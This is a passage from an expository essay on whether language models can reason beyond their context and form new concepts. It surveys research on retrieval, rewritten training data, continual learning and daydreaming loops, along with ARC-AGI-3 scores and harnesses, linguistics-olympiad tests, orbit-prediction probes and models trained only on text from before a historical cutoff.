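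In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations, and the score rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the score stayed at 17%, so the improvement depended on the coordinates being correct. This agrees with the earlier finding that a model can draw new inferences from a fact only if it represented the relevant knowledge in a usable form before fine-tuning.

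The results from the best of these models come closer to a test of novel concept formation than the mixture of functions did. Nobody gave the models the idea of a map, and they had no word for it, but they formed one because it helped them predict the data, then used it in a task they had not practised. The concept was new to the models, though people have had it for a very long time. The result is modest, since the researchers chose relations that a map explains neatly, and even the best model got half of the test questions wrong.

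Fine-tuning was much worse at creating such structure. Yang and Park pretrained some models on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and these models formed two separate maps. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing relations. The two maps blurred into each other without joining, the average score on the angle test was 11%, and none of 25 runs generalised. The maps joined only when they trained the model to copy the internal activations of another model that had seen both groups of cities together from the start.

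These networks are tiny, and a large model may be better at reorganising what it has learned. Two of the other 2026 experiments used OLMo 3 and GPT-4.1, which are not among the year's strongest models. But if the result holds for large models, most tests of inductive OOCR have looked for new concepts at the wrong stage. They rely on fine-tuning, which is good at finding a concept the model already has, while new ones may form mainly in pretraining, where experimenters can rarely control a large model's training data.

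## Whether written reasoning, retrieval and rewritten data close the gap

One could argue that all these failures, though real, hardly matter. GPT-4o did well on SOCRATES once it could write out its steps, and most users don't care whether a model reaches an answer in one forward pass or a hundred. If a model can bring the facts it needs into its context window and reason about them there, weak OOCR may be no worse a handicap than a person's inability to do long division in their head.

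How good this reply is depends on how much of the connection the question already contains. Suppose one medical paper reports that a supplement thins the blood, and another, on a different subject, reports that patients with a certain disease have unusually thick blood. If someone asks whether the supplement might treat the disease, the model only has to find the link between them, which is blood thickness. If someone asks what might treat the disease, the model has to find the supplement too. If nobody asks, the model has to notice the connection itself, which is closest to what Patel found missing.

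### Written reasoning

Writing out steps helps a model use a fact it has recalled, as the comparisons of birth dates showed, and it also helps the model recall the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested frontier models on questions that each needed only one fact, and found that the models could recall 10–20% of the facts only if they reasoned in writing first. The paper concludes that reasoning mainly helps models find facts they have stored, rather than derive answers from other facts or make more varied guesses, because it recovered only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

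*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports a similar effect when a model gets many attempts at each question and needs only one right answer. Reasoning still raised the score, so some answers had been practically out of reach without it. According to the paper, reasoning helps because extra tokens give the model more forward passes in which to compute, and because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve, much as listing an actor's films can help someone remember the actor's name.

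This takes computing time and adds a source of error, since a model that invents a related fact along the way is less likely to answer correctly. Models also don't do this kind of reasoning as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recalled facts better when prompted to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Training that rewarded correct answers improved their recall, so part of the weakness may come from what developers have chosen to train models to do.

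However, a model that reasons in writing still has to recall the right fact. It starts with facts it associates with the question and moves on to related ones. A model asked who directed "A Journey Through Time" could list directors and recall each one's films, which uses the fact in the direction the model learned it, but this works only if the list includes Daphne Barrington. A model asked what might treat the disease could write that patients have thick blood and then list substances that thin it. But if the disease has 50 known features and 100 substances affect each of them, the model has 5,000 candidates, and the question gives it no reason to start with blood.

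### Retrieval

A model doesn't need to recall a fact from its weights if a search program can find a document that states it and put that document in the prompt. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested what this kind of retrieval adds to training. Latent learning means learning something that is of no use at the time, and the term comes from early experiments with rats in mazes. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed, but rushed to the right place when they were hungry or thirsty later.

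The researchers think language models mostly lack this ability, and they consider the reversal curse one example of this. Let x be the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", t the question "Who did Plato teach?" and t′ the question "Who taught Aristotle?". Training on the sequence [x, t, f(x, t)], where f(x, t) is the answer to t, generally enables a model to answer t later without x in the prompt. The researchers claim that this training does not generally teach the model to answer t′ without x.

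The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to test this. In one test, each of 4,096 codebooks replaced 40 input symbols with symbols from a larger set. Some training documents defined a codebook, some contained messages encoded with it, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some substitutions out of every encoded message, so those substitutions appeared only in the definitions. The models could recite these definitions and could apply the substitutions when the definition was in the prompt. Without it, they scored close to zero on messages that used only those substitutions.

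A second test gives stronger evidence for the reversal curse than the original experiments did. Models were trained on 20,000 facts in one direction and on the converses of all but 200 of them, yet they scored close to zero on the 200 missing converses. Training on the other 99% did not teach them to reverse a new fact from memory.

The researchers then gave the models an *oracle*, a retrieval system that always supplies at least one relevant document, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. With it, the models largely solved both tests. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did training on more text at each step. Retrieval helped this much only if the models had learned to reason about information in their context. When the researchers removed the training documents that showed a fact being used in context, accuracy with the oracle was only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on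 the codebooks.

The benefit was smaller in a maze task more like the rats' task. Agents learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze, and the researchers then tested them on the other five, which the agents had often passed. Retrieving past episodes helped, but the agents still did much worse on these five than on the objects they had learned to find. The task required planning a long route from a memory, which is harder than reading an answer from a sentence.

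The researchers acknowledge that the oracle skips the hardest part of retrieval, which in a real system is finding the right document. An ordinary search would probably succeed with "Who taught Aristotle?", which shares two words with the sentence it needs to find. The paper on the supplement never mentions the disease, so a search for the disease would miss it. The model would first have to think of searching for blood thinners, which brings back the problem of choosing what to recall.

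Models often misuse documents even when the right ones are in the prompt. *CL-bench Life* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, contains 405 tasks based on everyday material such as group chats, scattered notes and exercise logs, and each prompt includes everything the model needs. GPT-5.4, the best of the ten models tested, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. In one task about a workplace chat, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that the woman who had created the channel was in charge and that the real decision-maker was her subordinate.

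The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. An answer solves a task only if it meets all of the roughly 13 criteria. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 88% of the time would solve about 19% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the criteria on about 77% of the tasks. The models tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra.

Depending on the model, 76% to 84% of failures involved misinterpreting or wrongly combining information in the prompt, and 35% to 45% involved overlooking some of it (a single failure could involve both). GPT-5.4 did best on the longest prompts, so length was not the main problem. Putting facts in the context window therefore makes reasoning about them easier, but not reliable.

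### Rewritten training data

Developers can also have a model do the reasoning in advance and train on the results. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared these two ways of learning on the same invented facts, then tried to combine their advantages. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

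The first test used Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities. The facts were written with the name first, and the model had to choose which of four names matched a description. With the whole dataset in its prompt, it was almost always right. After ordinary fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning had taught it to produce certain other names after a description, so it chose one of those instead. The near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards wrong answers as well as a failure to learn the right one.

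A larger dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for the nouns, verbs and adjectives. The documents might state that gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and that abmes are rony (warm-blooded), and the model had to infer that gruds are rony. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning overall, though by varying amounts. This time the fine-tuned model beat chance on reversals, probably because it could reach the answer indirectly, through associations with related facts. Both methods struggled with categories for which the training set gave only the parent category.

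The researchers then had a language model expand the training data in two ways. In *local* augmentation, it rephrased and reversed individual sentences. In *global* augmentation, it received the full dataset and one document from it, then wrote as many consequences of that document as it could. Fine-tuning on the expanded data almost matched in-context learning on the celebrity dataset and often outperformed it on the other datasets.

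This is no drawback for a user who wants the right answer. But as with Golovneva and colleagues' reversed training text, the new data may supply the conclusion being tested, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model can draw conclusions through fine-tuning alone.

The computation needed for global augmentation also grows quickly, because each document needs a prompt that contains all the others. For a dataset of 2,200 documents, the model has to process about 4.8 million documents' worth of text (2,200 × 2,200). Reusing computation between prompts would reduce this, but a pretraining set of billions of documents would not fit in a prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found that even their largest datasets caused interference in the prompt, and used only an eighth of the documents when testing in-context learning.

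In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested the approach on more realistic material. They invented 75 news items, 15 each about mathematics, coding, scientific or historical discoveries, record-breaking and world events, and wrote five multiple-choice questions about each item. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one of the questions is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28). Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights did well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on it.

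The researchers had the models paraphrase the news, write about its implications, or produce questions and answers about it. In the question-and-answer method, called Self-QA, the model wrote questions in one conversation and answered them in another, with the news in its prompt both times. The training examples included the questions and answers but not the news. Self-QA worked best, and in mathematics and coding it brought the larger models close to the scores they got with the news in the prompt. It helped less in the other three domains, and paraphrasing helped little.

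Each news item was usually only a sentence or two long, but training on it used 1,024 generated conversations and up to four passes over them. The comparison also somewhat favors fine-tuning, because Park and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run. As in the tests of implanted facts, the models could reason in writing before answering, so success did not require OOCR.

Most surprisingly, the models learned almost nothing when Park and colleagues put the news before the questions and answers in each training example. They call this *contextual shadowing*. The model can predict the answers from the news in its context, so training stores little of it in the weights. Lampinen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why splitting their rewritten documents into single sentences improved the results. For the same reason, textbooks that define a term and then use it may teach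 models less than one would expect.

Rewriting data also requires guessing in advance which future tasks will matter, as *Latent learning* points out, whereas retrieval happens after the question is known. A model expanding the paper about the supplement would probably write many sentences about thin blood, but it would mention the disease only if the other paper was in its prompt or it made the connection by itself.

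### Learning after deployment

Training usually stops before a model is released, so the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless another system stores it. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern compares such a model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new long-term memories. Gwern knows of no one with this condition who has produced a major new idea, and thinks this memory limit alone might explain why language models had not produced one either.

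The simplest remedy is to give the model an external memory and leave its weights unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with Mistral Large on a difficult benchmark. Without memory, the model succeeded on 6.4% of attempts. Learning from experience raised this to 10.3%, and learning from instruction to 17.0%. On the 84 tasks the model could not do without memory, instruction led to 22 successes and experience to five. But the agent that learned from experience retained 88% of its earlier solutions, compared with 65% for the one that learned from instruction.

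Other systems update the weights. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts lessons from a model's past interactions, then trains the model to act as if those lessons were in its prompt. This applies the idea behind rewritten data to a model's own experience. Extracted lessons worked better than raw transcripts, and the models improved over successive rounds without losing their other abilities, but the experiments used only text-based games.

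Changing the prompt and changing the weights have different strengths. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on sequences of tasks. Methods that changed only the prompt adapted quickly to each new set of tasks but did worse on later sets. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn rewards, worked best for facts that had changed since training, though errors in the reward signal could make it learn the wrong thing.

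*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built by more than 50 experts, tests how well agents do professional work. Each task has five levels, with later levels building on earlier ones, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

These figures don't show whether the system learned from experience. An agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete all five levels about 24% of the time (0.75⁵) and clear about 46% of the levels overall. The real scores are very close to these. Later levels may be harder, in which case a constant pass rate would be evidence of learning. Testing this would require comparing agents that had played the earlier levels with agents that started at the later ones.

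*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) proposes a benchmark that measures the effect of earlier experience more directly, in a setting closer to research. An agent works through a series of machine-learning problems, forming hypotheses and running code on each. The benchmark records how the agent's earlier work changes where it starts, what it explores and its final results.

Continual learning would stop agents from forgetting what they learn, but most of these tests measure whether agents get better at related tasks, where they can tell from the new task which experience to use. An agent could do very well on them without connecting the supplement to the disease.

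### A search that nobody asked for

Gwern's second explanation is that people go on thinking when they have no task. Ideas often come to them during a walk or a shower, sometimes about things they haven't considered for years, whereas a language model only runs when someone prompts it. The essay suggests giving models a similar background process, called a *daydreaming loop*:

1. A program picks two concepts at random from a store.
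2. A language model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious, such as an analogy or a testable hypothesis.
3. A second prompt has a model act as a critic and score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the good results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with other concepts.

The loop relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. It searches only pairs, because a useful pair becomes a single item that can combine with a third. The search would miss a useful group of three that contains no interesting pair, but Gwern thinks such groups may be too rare to matter.

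The difficulty is the number of pairs. A store of n concepts has n(n − 1)/2 of them, so doubling the store makes the search about four times as long. If examining a pair costs c and a fraction h of pairs lead to a useful idea, then

cost of a full search = c · n(n − 1)/2, and cost per useful idea = c/h.

Gwern gives no price per pair and no measured hit rate, so the table assumes, for illustration, that generating and judging an idea costs one cent and that one pair in a million is useful.

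| Concepts in the store | Possible pairs | Cost of examining them all | Useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about $5,000 | 0 or 1 |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | $50 million | 5,000 |
| 10 million | 50 trillion | $500 billion | 50 million |

On these assumptions, a useful idea costs $10,000, which many research laboratories would happily pay. If only one pair in a billion were useful, it would cost $10 million. The cost depends heavily on the hit rate, which nobody has measured. Gwern's rough estimate that daydreaming might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use is based on a comparison with human thought, not on a test of the loop.

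The critic also has to be extremely accurate. Suppose it accepts every useful idea and wrongly accepts one useless idea in a thousand. In the store of 100,000 concepts, it would pass about 5 million useless ideas along with the 5,000 useful ones. Paying a specialist $100 to check each would cost about $500 million, ten times as much as the search. Other systems search for solutions to a problem someone has chosen, often with a program that can test each attempt. These systems largely avoid this difficulty, and some have contributed to real discoveries.

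Two experiments from 2026 resemble parts of the loop. *ReMIND* (2026) describes a system inspired by dreaming, in which one module generates unusual combinations of ideas and another judges them. It produced good ideas in only some runs. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), models kept writing without further prompts, using their own output as the next input. Occasional changes of subject led other models to rate the text as more surprising and better connected, which gives some support to bringing in distant concepts. But those judging models sometimes missed things that changed the result, and ratings of surprise do not show that an idea is true or useful. In a related test, a different way of choosing tokens made the wording more original but had no detectable effect on the ideas.

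A better way of choosing pairs would help more than a cheaper model. Suppose a rule discards 99% of the pairs in the store of 100,000 but keeps half of the useful ones. The search then costs $500,000 and finds 2,500 useful ideas, at $200 each, and the critic wrongly passes only about 50,000 useless ones. Gwern warns that the most valuable connections may be between concepts that seem unrelated, and the obvious rule of keeping only pairs that seem related would discard those. Rejected pairs also need checking again, because they may become useful when the store changes.

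OOCR could provide a better rule. All training documents change the same weights, so a model might come to represent both the supplement and the disease partly in terms of blood thickness, without ever comparing the two papers. It would then tend to produce one when given the other. This tendency could be unreliable, because the model could check each pair with written reasoning. If useful pairs came up 50 times as often as chance, the cost of an idea would fall from $10,000 to $200, as much as with the rule above.

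## Tests of whether models can form new concepts

A model that linked the supplement to the disease would have made a useful discovery without forming a new concept, since doctors already know about the supplement, the disease and blood thickness. Tests of concept formation vary in how much more than this they require. Some give the model an unfamiliar rule to apply. Others give it examples from which it must work out the rule, and the most demanding test whether it can form an idea that nobody had when the training text was written. Models have improved very quickly at working out rules from examples. There is little evidence on whether they can form ideas that nobody gave them, and most of it comes from small or specialised networks.

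### Applying a rule from the prompt

Psychologists separate a concept from a habit by changing the setting in which people normally use it. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes how Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles. If abcd turns into abce, then ijkl should turn into ijkm. They then gave the same kind of puzzle with an altered alphabet, such as one where b and u had swapped places, so that b came after t. People still did well, but all the GPT models they tested, which are now several generations old, did worse.

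In *Position*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested models in programming languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainf**k has only eight single-character commands, and Befunge arranges its code on a two-dimensional grid. The tasks, such as sorting five items or printing a two-letter word, are easy for models in Python. Each prompt contained the full rules of the language and up to ten worked examples.

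The six models averaged 12% in Brainf**k and 29% in Befunge. Giving them ten examples instead of one raised the Brainf**k average by only about 4%. In Befunge, every model given ten examples could print words at least 72% of the time, but almost no attempt to calculate factorials or Fibonacci numbers succeeded. Han and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning was tied to the material they learned it from.

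This result needs updating because none of the six models tested is current. They included GPT-4o and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In Brainf**k, o1 did far better than the others, although it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. It was also the only one trained extensively to reason through reinforcement learning, which is now routine for frontier models. A new version of the test should include human programmers, who would also find Brainf**k hard, and let both the models and the programmers run their code.

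Even a perfect score would only show that a model can use a concept the prompt defines. The models already had the concept of sorting, and the prompt described how the language worked.

### Finding the rule in a few examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and has a different rule for turning the first grid in a pair into the second. For example, everything might disappear except the largest shape, or loose squares might fall as if under gravity. The solver then gets one more grid and has to produce its partner.

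*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 version in which several rules often apply in sequence. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026.

These scores are weaker evidence of general ability than they would have been in 2019. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The model had received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC or explained which colour each number stood for. Its training data apparently included enough ARC material for it to recognise the format.

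ARC Prize suspects that frontier models have trained, intentionally or not, on a very large number of puzzles similar to those in its tests. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After enough of this training, most new puzzles will resemble one the model has already solved.

Even a much smaller network can do well on ARC-AGI-1 with specialised training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public evaluation set with two attempts per puzzle. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

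Both versions of ARC-AGI test whether a solver can infer concepts that people already have. Their designers deliberately use only ideas that psychologists think people acquire very early, such as objects, symmetry, and the difference between inside and outside. ARC-AGI-2 also requires solvers to combine several of these ideas, but the designers have already chosen the combination in each puzzle.

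### Games without instructions

The third version, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the paired grids with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a square. No text explains what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to work out what they are from how they behave. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

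The designers tried to keep familiar knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters or numbers, no recognisable pictures such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

A player's score depends on the number of actions it takes, including those spent exploring. Let h be the number of actions taken by the middle performer among people who completed a level, and a the number taken by the model. The model's score for that level is

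(h ÷ a)²,

with a cap for models that need many fewer actions than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level that the model does not complete counts as zero. A score of 60% can therefore mean that the model failed some levels, completed them inefficiently, or both.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level, so a typical person could not necessarily solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the easier public set.

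The next table shows scores on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Claude Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's July report on that model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.4% |
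| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The models that scored below 1% may still have been able to find some of the rules. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a *harness* from Duke University. A harness is a program that connects a model to a test, passes it information and controls what it can remember. On another game, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize took this to mean that the harness supplied a strategy that suited some games, and that the way the games were presented did not hold the models back.

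*DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the second part of that conclusion. It rebuilt the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of large grids. In this form, it did not find the advantage in number of steps that people have in the originals, even though it compared them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release. Five games are too few to settle the matter, but the early scores probably reflected difficulty with the grids as well as the rules.

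### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Astra's score rises from 62.7% with the Standard harness to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness because the second keeps much more of the model's earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, this harness *compacts* it, replacing the older part with a shorter version.

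OpenAI had described the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than the company expected. After every action, the harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

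Developers can also set how much a model reasons before it acts. For Astra, this setting mattered far less than the harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with a little. This may be because a model that does not reason in private writes more of its thoughts in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, Astra may have found many of the rules in the Standard runs but lost track of them.

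Which score is fairer depends on the purpose. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the right one for comparing companies, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, objects to harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The adapter's settings meet that condition. The adapter score is more informative about whether a model can find an unfamiliar rule, because human players also keep their thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard score also measures how well the model can summarise what it has found for a reader who remembers none of it.

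TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

Astra also needed little experience with each game. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could complete the games. Human testers still cost less, however. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved, while Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game.

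While playing, Astra developed a shorthand in its notes for objects and operations. In one game it planned its moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 identified two mechanisms by colour. Claude Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections. Both models did more than match patterns, since they chose what to represent and then used it to plan. But a new notation is not always a new concept, and designers had built the mechanisms from objects, movement and simple physics. The games mostly test whether models can infer concepts that people already have and, to some extent, combine them usefully.

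ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, and points out that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. A harder test could use games in which familiar ideas about objects and motion mislead the player. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, recommends new games that challenge such ideas, partly because models with good harnesses now score close to the maximum on the public games.

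### Grammar from a page of examples

Puzzles can use the rules of real languages instead of invented ones. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, secondary-school students get a small sample of a language they have probably never seen, with some translations, and have to work out enough of its rules to translate new sentences. They don't need to know any linguistics. The 2026 problems included colour words in Yélî Dnye, kinship terms in Sakurabiat and verb forms in Komnzo.

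*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on these problems before they were published. Members of the olympiad's jury marked a few models' answers by the same rules as the students' answers, without knowing which model had produced them. Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. Earlier research had consistently found that even the best reasoning models did poorly on such problems.

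The jury gives separate marks for explaining the rules, so a solver cannot do well just by guessing plausible translations. Sánchez and colleagues also checked whether the models relied on prior knowledge. The strongest models may have known something about a few of the languages, but this did not help them significantly.

Systems that used little computing power did much worse. In another part of the challenge, 46 teams made 731 submissions of programs that could run on one modest graphics processor in 30 minutes. The jury marked two of these systems, and both scored in the range of the bottom 5% of students. Automatic scoring understated this difference, because it gave weak systems about 13 points too many and strong ones too few.

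A kinship system may use one word for relatives that English separates, so the solver may have to find a way of grouping people that has no English name. That requires more than spotting the largest shape in a grid. But the language's speakers already use that grouping, and linguists have described many such systems in print. So the linguistics olympiad, like the grid puzzles, tests whether a model can infer existing concepts, although these may be very rare in its training text.

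### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In grids, games and grammar problems, the solver knows there is a rule to find. A scientist may have data that an existing method predicts quite well and still look for a better concept behind them. Johannes Kepler could describe the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century. Later in the century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force between any two bodies,

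F = G·m₁·m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns anything like this force. They trained one from scratch on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits very accurately. But either Kepler's approach or Newton's could produce accurate predictions, so the researchers needed a way to tell which one the model relied on.

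Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a model extends a small amount of new information:

1. Choose a theory that might underlie the model's predictions, such as Newton's.
2. Fine-tune the model on a few values of a quantity that follows from the theory, in this case the force on a planet.
3. Have the model predict the quantity in cases it has not seen.
4. Check whether its predictions follow the theory.

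A model that already organises orbits by forces should need only a few examples to predict the rest, while one that organises them another way will fit the examples but predict other cases wrongly.

The transformer predicted forces poorly. The researchers then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The same search recovered Newton's law when applied to a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions, so the search method did not cause the failure.

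They also tried several large language models from 2025, giving them some of the force values in the prompt. Newton's law had certainly appeared many times in these models' training data, but their predictions for further values did not follow it either. This result is closer to the complaint about unused knowledge than to concept formation, since the models only had to recognise that a law from their training applied to the numbers in the prompt.

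A further experiment suggests that a network may instead learn just enough to predict a legal move. Models trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello tended to treat two different boards as alike if both allowed the same next moves, which discards differences that matter for other questions about the board.

A critic can answer that training did not reward the orbit model for learning about forces if an ellipse was enough to predict a planet's next position. The force on a planet also depends on the planet's mass, which can barely be inferred from its orbit around a much heavier sun, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but takes proportionally more force to accelerate. A model trained on orbits alone could not be expected to know the mass. But not knowing the mass does not explain why the formulas were wrong about distance, which can be inferred from the orbits.

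A failed probe also does not prove that the structure is missing, because Yang and Park found that models with the same training differed widely in whether fine-tuning could make use of their internal maps. But if the transformer did represent forces in some inaccessible form, it still could not apply that representation to new questions, which is the purpose of having a concept.

Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that what a transformer learns about orbits depends on how it is trained. When they had it predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to its input positions, it learned to represent orbits as ellipses. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, it learned to represent forces. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it, but one given only the last few positions has to work out how the motion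 is changing. The failure is therefore not inherent in transformers. However, the researchers chose the restriction knowing which theory they wanted the network to learn, and Newton had no such guidance.

Force is an old idea, but it was absent from this network's training data. If an unrestricted model had found it, that would have been much closer to discovering the concept of entropy than anything in ARC-AGI is, because neither the data nor a prompt would have supplied the concept.

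### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed applying the same idea to history. Developers would train a model only on text written up to, say, 1911, and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The model could not have read the answer, and the researchers would know what a good answer looks like. When a current model proposes an important new theory, researchers usually have to wait for experts to decide whether it is any good.

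The cutoff date determines what the test measures. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and mathematicians had described curved spaces. Completing general relativity from there would be an extraordinary achievement for a model, but many of the concepts it combined would have come from other people. With an earlier cutoff, the model would have to invent more and would have less evidence to work from. Nearly every physicist of 1911 would also have failed the test, so failure would be little evidence that a system lacked ordinary human intelligence.

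Researchers have begun to build models with historical cutoffs, but not yet on the scale this test requires. Ranke-4B, a project by researchers in Zurich and Cologne, has versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Each version has four billion weights and was trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text. The project is mainly meant to let historians question a model that has no information about later events, and it doesn't aim to produce new theories.

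Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026, is larger, with 13 billion weights, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested it on short exercises in Python, a programming language that appeared about sixty years after its cutoff, with a few example programs in the prompt. It solved some simple ones, mostly by making small changes to an example. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forwards, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This required understanding that decoding reverses encoding, and applying that in a notation absent from its training data. That is a real achievement for a model with such an early cutoff, but the prompt supplied all the new information it needed.

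Michael Hla came closest to Hassabis's proposal in 2026 by training a small model on text from before 1900 and describing later experiments to it. Some of its answers stated that light consists of definite quantities of energy, or suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla considers the model too small for sustained reasoning and treats these answers as glimpses of intuition. They are also hard to interpret because picking out the experiments that led to quantum theory is already part of the discovery, and because a person who knows the right answer will find it easily among many vague or mistaken ones.

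*Leakage* is a persistent problem for these models. A book from 1890 may exist online only in an edition with a modern introduction, and library records often give the wrong date. Talkie's developers found that it had learned some facts about the Second World War and the period after it, despite their filters. A leaked sentence about curved space-time would be much harder to notice than leaked facts about a war, and it could invalidate the whole test. Information can also leak when developers use a present-day model to train the historical one to hold a conversation.

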